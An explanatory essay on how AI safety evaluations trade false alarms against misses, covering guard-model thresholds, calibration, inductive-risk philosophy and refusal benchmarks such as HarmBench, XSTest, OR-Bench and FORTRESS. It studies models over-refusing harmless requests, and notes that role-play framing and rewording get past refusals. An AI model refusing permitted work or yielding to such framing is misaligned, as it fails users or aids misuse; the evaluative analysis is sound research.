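# Choosing which error counts as harm in AI safety evaluations

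## The two errors and the threshold between them

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI system causes harm or helps people cause it. In some tests, evaluators send a model requests and grade its answers. Others examine the filters that developers put around a model, including guard models, which are separate models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Almost all of these tests involve sorting items into harmful and harmless, and the sorting can mistake a harmless item for a harmful one or the reverse. For a given system, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so somebody has to decide how many of each to accept, a decision that is partly moral and often goes unrecorded.

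Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to clean safely, but a few may want to hurt themselves or someone else, and they can use exactly the same words. If the chatbot refuses someone who wants to clean safely, it has treated a harmless request as harmful, which is a false alarm. If it answers someone who means to make the gas, it has treated a harmful request as harmless, which is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a system flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and recall is the share it catches, so the two sum to one. When the false alarm is a model's own refusal, researchers call it over-refusal.

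Statisticians usually speak of false positives and false negatives instead. Those names are ambiguous because "positive" means only "the thing this test looks for", and safety tests look for different things. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a paper on defences for AI agents, a false positive is a benign case that the defence flags as risky. In a benchmark of attacks, the positive is a successful attack, so a false positive is an answer that the grader wrongly scores as a breach, which harms no user. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, judges whole models, so a false positive is a finding that a model can produce some harmful output when it cannot. When a test looks for safety, the meaning is reversed, and a false positive is a harmful item that passes as safe.

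The industry consortium MLCommons avoided the confusion in *AILuminate* (2025), its safety benchmark for chat models, by naming the error. Its "false-safe rate" is how often the benchmark's automatic evaluator classes a rule-breaking answer as safe. MLCommons was unusually open about treating this error as the more important one, and designed the evaluator to minimise it. It reasoned that most of the models it tests have had safety training and rarely break the rules, so the evaluator has to catch the few cases that occur.

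### Scores and thresholds

Most filters produce a score rather than a plain yes or no. The forum post *PSA* explains to alignment researchers that this score can be read loosely as the classifier's confidence. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it.

In a toy example, a filter scores five harmless requests at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and five harmful ones at 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags one harmless request and four harmful ones, so its false-alarm rate is 20% and its recall is 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% but doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.75 removes every false alarm but reduces recall to 60%. Each pair of false-alarm rate and recall is called an operating point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve runs through all the operating points, with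 the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical.

Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve. Only a better detector raises the curve, reducing both errors at once. A common summary of the curve is the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. In the toy case, that happens in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Because the AUROC is the same at every threshold, it does not show what the system will do in use.

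### The price of each error

Choosing a point on the curve takes two further numbers. The base rate, π, is the share of all items that are harmful in a given setting. The cost ratio, λ, is how many times worse one miss is than one false alarm, in the judgment of whoever is choosing. If one false alarm costs one unit, the expected cost per item is

R = (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate) + π · λ · (miss rate).

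The left-hand term is the share of items that are harmless but flagged. The right-hand term is the share that are harmful but not flagged, multiplied by the weight given to a miss.

The best threshold follows from looking at one item at a time. Let p be the probability that this particular item is harmful. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p and costs one unit when it is, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − p. Letting it through costs λ with probability p, so the expected cost is λp. Flagging is the cheaper course, or at least no dearer, when 1 − p ≤ λp, which rearranges to

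flag when p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

If the two errors are equally bad, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.01, and it is right to flag even a request that is 99% likely to be innocent. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, as it might be for a filter that suspends accounts over mildly rude messages, λ is 1/9 and the threshold rises to 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, gives a more general form of the rule: take an action when the probability is at least c/(c + b), where c is the harm the action does when it is wrong and b is the benefit when it is right. Setting c to 1 and b to λ gives the rule for flagging.

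Many developers never choose a λ explicitly, but their thresholds imply one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, notes that the usual practice is to fix the threshold at 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, this treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For two of the guard models it tested, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, a threshold near 0.1 gave the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) set two thresholds for each of its guardrail classifiers. The "optimal" threshold maximises recall minus the false-alarm rate (the Youden index). The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier catches all of them, regardless of how many false alarms it raises.

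Calling the Youden threshold "optimal" is too strong, because it assumes a particular value of λ. Maximising recall minus the false-alarm rate is the same as minimising R when λ equals (1 − π)/π. That makes λ equal to 1 on a test set that is half harmful, and 9,999 in traffic where one request in ten thousand is harmful. A developer who uses the index in both settings therefore changes the moral judgment of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm by a factor of about 10,000, even though the formula stays the same.

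### When harmful items are rare

Harmful requests are usually a small part of what a deployed system receives, which lowers a filter's precision, the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful, more than most people expect. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, so the precision is about 0.94%.

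The same filter, with the same two rates, would look excellent on a balanced test. *Beyond Red-Teaming* evaluated its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. On a set with that mix, the filter would catch 95 harmful records and raise one false alarm, for a precision of 99%.

Despite its low precision, the filter may be worth running if the 95 attempts it stops are terrible enough to justify 9,999 needless refusals. Under the cost formula, it is better than no filter only if λ is above about 105, because it prevents 95 misses but adds 9,999 false alarms. At λ = 99, even perfect recall would not be enough, since preventing all 100 misses would remove 9,900 units from the total and the false alarms would add 9,999. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with recall unchanged, would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 and make the filter worth running for any λ above roughly 11.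 When harm is this rare, most of the gain lies at the far left of the ROC curve, where the false-alarm rate is lowest.

The base rate is often a guess. Kaur calculates how little evaluators can learn about rare events from a modest test. Suppose they want to know whether a model gives harmful answers once in a thousand prompts or half as often. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence. Estimating the share of harmful requests in real traffic from a small sample is hard for the same reason. Because π and λ enter the right-hand term of the formula only as a product, a tenfold error in estimating how common harm is distorts the choice of operating point roughly as much as a tenfold error in estimating how bad it is.

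### Scores that are not probabilities

The threshold rule requires a calibrated classifier, meaning one whose scores match frequencies, so that one in five of the items it scores at 0.2 is harmful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* stresses this condition because an overconfident model will trigger the action too often. Guard models do not reliably meet this condition. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for several of them. Its own LLaDA-Guard had the smallest gap, at 0.0875, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard gave less reliable confidence estimates despite being two of the strongest at classifying. Qwen3Guard also made noticeably more errors with confidence above 90%. A developer who wants to set λ deliberately may therefore need a different model from the one that ranks highest on a classification leaderboard.

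Rarity also causes a calibration problem. Suppose a guard model is perfectly calibrated on training data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only one request in ten thousand is harmful in deployment, and the two classes otherwise look as they did in training, the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, a probability just under 1%. The seemingly strict threshold of 0.99 then corresponds to a λ of about 101.

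Some filters hardly have a threshold to move, so a deployer who wants a different balance between the two errors from the built-in one can do very little to change it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs a label directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at practically zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-alarm rate was limited to 1%. The label-only guard spread its scores smoothly, and a single correction reduced its average calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

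### Where the cost ratio gets in

A judgment about the two errors can enter a classifier at three stages, which are not interchangeable: when people label the data, when developers write the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), and when somebody sets the threshold.

Labeling choices are the hardest to undo, because no later threshold can recover information that the labels discard. Suppose annotators label a hundred requests like the one about household cleaners, ten of them from people who mean harm, and their guidelines tell them to mark every doubtful request as harmful. A classifier that learns these labels well will score all hundred near 1. A deployer who thinks the two errors are equally bad and sets the threshold at 0.5 will refuse all of them, although the true probability of harm is 0.1 and the rule for λ = 1 is to answer.

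Developers can weight the loss function so that errors on harmful items count λ times as much as errors on harmless ones, which pushes scores upward. For an item whose true probability of harm is p, the score that minimises the weighted loss is λp / (λp + 1 − p). With λ = 99, a true probability of 0.01 becomes a score of 0.5. So in principle, weighted training with the ordinary threshold of 0.5 flags the same items as neutral training with a threshold of 0.01. Combining weighted training with the 0.01 threshold applies the weighting twice, and the system then flags anything with a true probability above 1/(1 + 99²), or about one in 9,800. This mistake is easy to make when one team trains the model and another deploys it.

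In practice the two routes differ, because a model that learns imperfectly learns different things under different losses. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this, treating the loss function as a set of incentives. It challenges the "aligned learning premise", the belief that training a model on the human's own objective gives the best results by that objective.

The team used deep neural networks to make diagnoses from chest X-rays and vision transformers to classify everyday images from the CIFAR collections, both standard tasks. In the main comparisons, they picked one class to protect, such as pneumonia, and weighted it 99 to 1 against every other class. They trained one set of models on the weighted loss and another on an ordinary neutral loss, then adjusted the second set's predictions with the formula above. They scored both sets on the weighted loss,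 which only the first set had trained on, and on a measure of how good the final decisions were. Each figure below is an average over five training runs.

| Protected class | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: neutral training, then adjustment | Reduction in loss | Decision quality: weighted / neutral then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 / 0.309 |
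| Pneumothorax (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 / 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 / 0.333 |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 / 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 / 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 / 0.969 |

Neutral training followed by adjustment had the lower loss in every row. Its worst run beat the best run of weighted training in every row except infiltration. For pneumonia, the advantage held at every stage of training and in every run.

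Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a classifier learns from how it chooses an answer given what it has learned. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but a poor one for learning. With pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, an X-ray with a true probability of 0.2 should get a score of about 0.96, and one with a true probability of 0.6 a score of about 0.99. Telling these two patients apart hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to teach the model the difference. A neutral loss preserves the incentive to learn the difference, and the threshold can then account for the unequal weights.

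The adjustment is essential, because models trained neutrally without it did significantly worse on the weighted loss than models with weighted training. The finding therefore does not justify ignoring the cost ratio. Actual decisions also improved much less than the loss did, and for two of the chest conditions they did not improve at all. The models were not safety filters, and their tasks had many classes, while most filters have two. The paper also acknowledges that weighted training might give better incentives where the early learning is very easy. Still, the result shows that building the cost ratio into training does not necessarily help, which removes the most natural argument for doing so.

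Another practical reason to prefer the threshold is that people can see and change it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard platform that turns the model's preference between the words "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability and lets each deployer set the threshold on it. The paper argues that Qwen3Guard cannot offer the same control because it outputs only text labels. That claim seems too strong, since *Safety Reconstructed* obtained confidence estimates from Qwen3Guard, though it found them less trustworthy. Both papers compare Qwen3Guard, a rival, with their own product.

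### Who should judge how bad an error is

Measuring a classifier does not determine λ. Statisticians faced the same problem before classifiers existed. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) built their theory of testing on two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. They looked for rules that would not go wrong too often in the long run, without hoping to learn whether each separate hypothesis was true. Such a rule might reject a true hypothesis at most once in a hundred times and still reject false ones often enough. A developer who limits a filter's false-alarm rate to 1% and then makes recall as high as possible is using much the same method.

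Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between the two errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends, they wrote, on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and the ethical views of the day. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

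The philosopher Richard Rudner turned this into an argument about science in general. According to Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, and no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. To accept one is therefore to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, people should demand a great deal of evidence. They can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much less. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term of Carl Hempel's. (In the drug example the hypothesis is that the drug is safe, so accepting it wrongly is a miss, although a statistician might well call it a false positive.)

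Richard Jeffrey accepted the logic and drew the opposite conclusion. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) uses the example of a batch of polio vaccine. The hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus does not determine how anyone will use it. A physician may want to inoculate children and a veterinarian may want to inoculate pet monkeys, and the same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both uses will then be wrong about one of them. Adopting the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for every less dangerous use. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report a probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide.

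This division of labour is attractive for AI filters, and some engineering practice already follows it. Neutral training followed by adjustment implements Jeffrey's proposal. So does a guard model that outputs graded scores and lets the deployer set the threshold, since the deployer knows whether the users are schoolchildren or toxicologists. The point about the strictest standard also applies, because a model developer who sets one strict threshold for all customers imposes on every use the weighting of the two errors that suits the most dangerous one.

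Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again raises the question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest difficulties for the view. He also conceded that the view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to practise, and looks nothing like ordinary science, whose textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching a degree of confidence.

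Heather Douglas's answer is more concrete and more relevant to AI evaluation. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) argues that scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and describe their data, and that the people who are supposed to weigh these risks never see them. Her main case is a 1978 study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Others examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a panel of seven did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different counts. The seven experts could not agree among themselves and settled doubtful slides by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide benign will have few false alarms but more misses, and the regulation that follows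 may be too lax. Calling them all malignant has the opposite effects. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed visible poisoning, and most of the borderline slides came from those rats.

Any probability computed from such data already reflects the value judgment. A safety classifier likewise gives the probability that these annotators, following these guidelines, would label an item "harmful", so even a deployer who adjusts the threshold carefully is relying on someone else's decisions about doubtful cases. The threshold is the right place to set the cost ratio, but the labels also need to be checked for an implicit one. Douglas does limit the argument. The consequences of error hardly matter when there is almost no chance of error, and wanting something to be true is still no reason to believe it.

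Katie Steele answers Jeffrey differently in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but holds that scientists who advise policy makers must put their results into a form policy makers can use, and that for practical reasons doing so involves value judgments. The same applies to safety benchmarks. One goal of *AILuminate* is to provide a single top-level grade for people without technical training who are deciding whether to release or buy a system. These readers want a yes or no answer, and whoever sets the boundary between grades has weighed the two errors for them.

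The wider dispute is still open. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar fact that scientific knowledge is fallible. They hold that the thresholds of science are not arbitrary, and that letting social values set them would invite wishful thinking and make agreement harder, because evidence cannot settle disagreements about values. They may be right about physics, but they also accept that a narrower version of the argument from inductive risk has force where a claim has foreseeable practical consequences and nobody can withhold judgment, as in policy advice. A chatbot filter is in that position with every request. It has to do something with the question about household cleaners while the person waits, and even declining to decide can leave somebody worse off.

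## Refusal benchmarks that score one side or both

A refusal benchmark tests a model on hundreds or thousands of decisions like the one about household cleaners. Evaluators send the model a fixed set of requests, and a person or another model judges each reply. The benchmark can detect misses only if the set includes harmful requests, and false alarms only if it includes harmless ones.

### Tests with harmful requests only

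HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, is probably the best-known test for misses. Researchers use its 510 harmful behaviours to compare attacks that try to make a model carry them out. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a classifier judges that the model did what the attacker wanted. A program that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result.

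The same program would do just as well on AILuminate, because MLCommons grades a system on how often its answers to hazardous prompts break the rules, and a system that never answers never breaks them. The grade includes no harmless requests, so needless refusals don't lower it, and the strict automatic evaluator tilts the benchmark further toward avoiding misses. The grade is reasonable for a buyer who measures usefulness separately, but on its own it is a poor basis for choosing between two systems.

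Real leaderboards have the same gap. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts covering risks named in regulations and company policies, and a judge model scores each reply by how far it refuses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists results on a scale where 1 is perfect: 0.93 for GPT-5, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok-4. The program that refuses everything would score 1.00 and rank first. These scores therefore don't show whether GPT-5 is better than Gemini at recognising harmful requests or just more reluctant to answer.

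A good harm score can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) reanalysed results for 44 models from HELM, Stanford's project for running benchmarks under common conditions. The paper studied routers, programs that choose which of several models should answer a request. The model with the lowest harm rate gave harmful output on 3.3% of 393 harmful requests, about a tenth of the average for the pool, but it refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

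The model could still be a good choice despite that ratio. If the median model refuses 2% of harmless requests, the safest one refuses about 3%, and many deployers would accept that for a tenfold reduction in harm. If the median is 20%, the safest model refuses about a third of harmless requests, and few people would want it as a general assistant. A deployer needs the false-alarm rate itself to decide, and a harm-only ranking omits it.

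### How harmless requests came in

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure how often models refuse safe requests. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts, just as a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on HarmBench.

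XSTest uses safe prompts chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, so the false-alarm rate on them is much higher than the one ordinary users meet. A model could refuse 10% of these prompts and still refuse only one in a thousand harmless requests in use. The rate is useful for comparing models, but putting it into the cost formula would wrongly treat the 250 safe prompts as a sample of traffic.

OR-Bench greatly expanded this kind of testing. Cui and colleagues used language models to generate about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but are not, and added a smaller set of toxic prompts as a check. Among the models they tested, those that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

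A correlation across models could arise because developers built detectors of similar quality and picked different operating points, so it does not prove that a developer must accept more false alarms to get fewer misses. Experiments on single models give better evidence. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more harmful prompts, but also more harmless prompts that looked alarming. The two larger models ended up refusing over 90% of harmful prompts, while their refusals of the harmless ones rose above 20%.

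Their explanation is that training on one prompt changes the response to another roughly in proportion to how similar the model's gradients are for the two. (The gradient is the direction in which training would adjust the model's parameters.) Harmful and merely alarming prompts had very similar gradients, and ordinary safety training barely changed that similarity. Training on one group therefore also changed the model's responses to the other.

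The wording of the training answers turns out to matter a great deal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical safety-training answers into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows it. They then trained the same base models on different parts:

| Training answers | Llama-3.1-8B: safe XSTest prompts answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful prompts answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) | Mistral-7B: safe XSTest prompts answered | Mistral-7B: harmful prompts answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) |
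|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 2% / 2% | 49% | 1% / 0% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% / 6% | 75% | 4% / 6% |
| Reason that names the specific request | 80% | 4% / 5% | 83% | 6% / 8% |

Kim and Kim conclude that training on reasons alone keeps safety at a comparable level. That is fair for many purposes, but it depends on a judgment about λ, how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the Llama model, dropping the stock refusal cut false alarms on XSTest by 32 points and raised misses on MaliciousInstruct by 4 points. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the change is worth making unless a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm. Someone worried about weapons would put λ far above eight. Still, the experiment shows that much of the over-refusal in these models came from a habit of phrasing, which developers can change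 with a much smaller loss of safety than the OR-Bench correlation suggests.

### Newer tests and what they call harmless

XSTest and OR-Bench use single prompts, and newer models handle many of their trick prompts correctly. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces two successors. One of them, XSB, has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts in twelve types. Many of the unsafe prompts are safe ones with as little changed as possible, so that strangling "a tangled mess of Christmas lights" becomes strangling a person. Human graders found that DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, Llama-3.3 5.4% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but its breakdown by prompt type supports the lower figure.) The order reversed on the unsafe prompts, where Qwen2-VL refused about 91%, Llama-3.3 84% and DeepSeek-R1 81%.

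The second test, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios, such as a game, a translation job or a magical world, with 20 prompts each. The model receives the scenario at the start and, as the conversation continues, up to four of its own earlier replies. Models complied far less often than on the first test. DeepSeek-R1 complied a little over 60% of the time, and Qwen2-VL refused around 70% of the prompts.

MS-XSB is one-sided in the opposite direction from HarmBench. It counts every prompt as safe within its scenario, so a model that answered everything would get full marks. Many of the prompts would be unsafe outside their scenarios, so the label "harmless" depends on taking the scenario at face value, which is what people who attack models with role-play hope for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes failures that clustered in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or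 role-play, where the model produced content it might otherwise have declined. Two teams could disagree about whether a refusal is a false alarm without either being mistaken, since a story about a wizard's assassination is harmless and a working procedure inside a story is not. But a developer who trains against MS-XSB alone will push the model towards the weakness that Anthropic found.

Another problem with refusal rates is that they count each prompt separately. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests and generated paraphrases of each. They compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and measured how differently the model processed the wording. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused nearly the same share of the collection (4.65% and 4.66%),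 but by their measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severe contradictions of something it had accepted, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. When Mistral refuses a question, a user or an attacker may therefore get an answer by rewording it.

Some prompts in that collection may be wrongly labeled harmless. A paraphrase was included only if its combined score from three automatic moderation tools fell between 0.30 and 0.70. This range selects prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful, where refusals are most informative. But the tools did not clearly classify these prompts as either, so some refusals counted as false may have been justified.

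### One model, two rankings

Recent evaluations more often run both kinds of test on the same models. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a study of whether written reasoning makes models safer, uses both harmful and benign prompts to distinguish a real improvement from a rise in over-refusal. FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, goes further by pairing each harmful prompt with a benign one.

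*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a benign prompt on a similar topic. Experienced red teamers, people who attack systems to test them, wrote the adversarial prompts. One asks for a version of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston with modern technology, including how the robbers systematically disable the security systems. Its benign counterpart asks for an account of the historical event.

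Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it names specific precursors for explosives. Three judge models answer every question, and the majority answer counts. A reply's harm score is the percentage of questions answered yes, and the average risk score is the mean harm score over all prompts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of benign prompts that the model refuses. Lower average risk and over-refusal scores are better.

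Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds a private set of prompts to the public ones, ranks models by risk alone but also lists their over-refusal scores. It gives both scores for 26 models. The table below shows nine of them, with their rank among the 26 on each score.

| Model | Average risk score | Place by risk | Over-refusal score | Place by over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 1 | 21.07 | 26 |
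| o3 | 16.01 | 2 | 7.42 | 24 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 4 | 5.05 | 19 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 8 | 1.89 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 11 | 13.16 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 14 | 1.09 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 16 | 1.68 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 25 | 1.58 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 26 | 0.49 | 1 |

The model with the lowest risk score has the highest over-refusal score, while DeepSeek R1 has the highest risk and the lowest over-refusal. Claude 4 Opus (thinking) is better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both scores, so comparing them needs no value judgment, but most comparisons do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score is 3.05 points lower than o3's, but its over-refusal score is 13.65 points higher. If we treat the risk score roughly as a miss rate and assume a test with equal numbers of each kind of prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the better choice only when λ is above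 about 4.5. DeepSeek R1 beats Claude 4 Opus (thinking) only when λ is below about 0.03, which means treating one false alarm as worse than 35 misses. Few people would defend that weighting, but a leaderboard based only on over-refusal would rank R1 first.

FORTRESS's over-refusal scores are low partly because its benign prompts are easy. A request for the history of a famous robbery is much more clearly harmless than the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Evaluators can greatly change a model's over-refusal rate by choosing how alarming the harmless prompts look, so the same model may score 2 on FORTRESS and 20 on another test.

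Averaging can also hide the over-refusal score. HELM Safety takes the unweighted mean of five tests, including HarmBench and XSTest. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), six models range from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench but only from 0.95 to 0.99 on XSTest. GPT-5 has the highest average and Grok-4 the lowest, and HarmBench accounts for 0.116 of the roughly 0.14 gap between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best XSTest score but ties for third on the average. Over-refusal counts toward the average but has almost no influence on the ranking.

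*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a Korean and English successor to FORTRESS, gives each rubric question a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to severity. A reply's score is the weighted share of questions answered yes, with a yes counting as a failure. If four questions have weights of 1, 1, 2 and 3, a reply that fails only the most serious one scores 3/7, or 43%, where an unweighted rubric would give 25%.

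Lee and colleagues kept a separate, unweighted over-refusal score, so refusing a hospital's question about nerve-agent treatment would count the same as refusing a schoolchild's question about a historical riot. Their main finding shows why the second score is needed. Models gave less harmful answers to the same adversarial requests in Korean than in English. That could mean better judgment, or it could mean that the models treat Korean itself as a warning sign, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues suspect.

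### The judge makes errors too

Whether a reply is a refusal, or a harmful answer, is itself the verdict of a classifier. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is m will then appear to have a rate of

s · m + f · (1 − m).

With s at 94% and f at 5%, a model that actually gives harmful answers 2% of the time appears to do so 6.8% of the time, while one that does so 60% of the time appears to do so 58.4% of the time. The judge's mistakes more than triple the first model's rate but barely change the second's, so a judge that is too quick to flag most distorts the scores of models that rarely give harmful answers.

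In early attack research, many graders counted an attack as a success whenever the model did not refuse, even if the reply was useless. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, gave an attack no credit if the model refused and otherwise scored the answer on how specific and convincing it was. They found that earlier methods had overstated how well many attacks worked, and that some attacks that got past a model's refusals also made its answers worse.

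The simplest judges look for phrases such as "sorry" or "I can't". Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page uses a fixed list of such phrases to sort the replies in its demonstration data, and Anonto and colleagues also label refusals this way. A phrase list can go wrong in both directions. Knight and colleagues point out that a model may refuse in its first sentence and then do what the user asked in the second paragraph. When asked how to blow up a house, one of the models that Kim and Kim trained on reasons alone explains that this is illegal and dangerous but never uses a refusal phrase, so a phrase list would count its safe reply as a harmful answer. Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge instead.

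Language models are better judges, but each balances missed harm against false flags differently. On the FORTRESS rubrics, OpenAI's o3 recognised 96.3% of what human graders marked as harmful, and 89.8% of its flags were correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised 91.2%, and 92.9% of its flags were correct. An evaluator who replaces Claude with o3 will therefore record more harm from the same replies. The majority vote of the three judges falls between the two, recognising 93.9% of the harm with 92.0% of its flags correct.

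A judge's published accuracy may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the scores it produces. For the over-refusal score, Knight and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and report 95.47% accuracy, 94.61% precision and 95.03% recall at spotting refusals. These figures imply that about 44% of the replies in the checking set were refusals and that the judge mistook about 4.2% of real answers for refusals. If it made that mistake equally often on the leaderboard, a model that answered every benign prompt would have an over-refusal score of about 4.2. Yet 14 of the 26 models score below that, and DeepSeek R1 scores 0.49, so the judge must make this mistake less often on the leaderboard's replies than on the checking set. The scores are therefore more reliable than the published figures suggest, but the judge's error rate on the leaderboard is unknown, and so is how much of a difference between 1.4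 and 1.9 comes from its errors.

Bhatti and Vaddina compared two published judges on the same replies from the 44 HELM models. The judges agreed on 82.8% of the verdicts about harm. On HarmBench they ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same order), but they disagreed about which model was safest, and their top fives shared three models. On over-refusal the correlation was only 0.50, and the top fives shared one model. Judges evidently agree less on what counts as an unnecessary refusal than on what counts as harm. The 1.62 figure also depends on such verdicts, so it is better evidence that a hidden downside exists than of its exact size.

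Their own harm label counts a reply as harmful if either of the two judges flags it. This misses fewer harmful replies but flags more harmless ones, the same trade-off as in AILuminate's evaluator. They also note that a judge can undercount harm. If it misses a fifth of the harmful replies and makes no other mistakes, the true rate is 1.25 times the reported one.

### Answers between refusing and complying

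Many good answers are neither refusals nor full compliance, the only two outcomes considered so far. Someone who asks about household cleaners might get a list of products to keep apart and advice on ventilation, but no help in producing gas on purpose. A benchmark with only two categories could count this reply as a partial refusal of a harmless person or as a partial success for a dangerous one.

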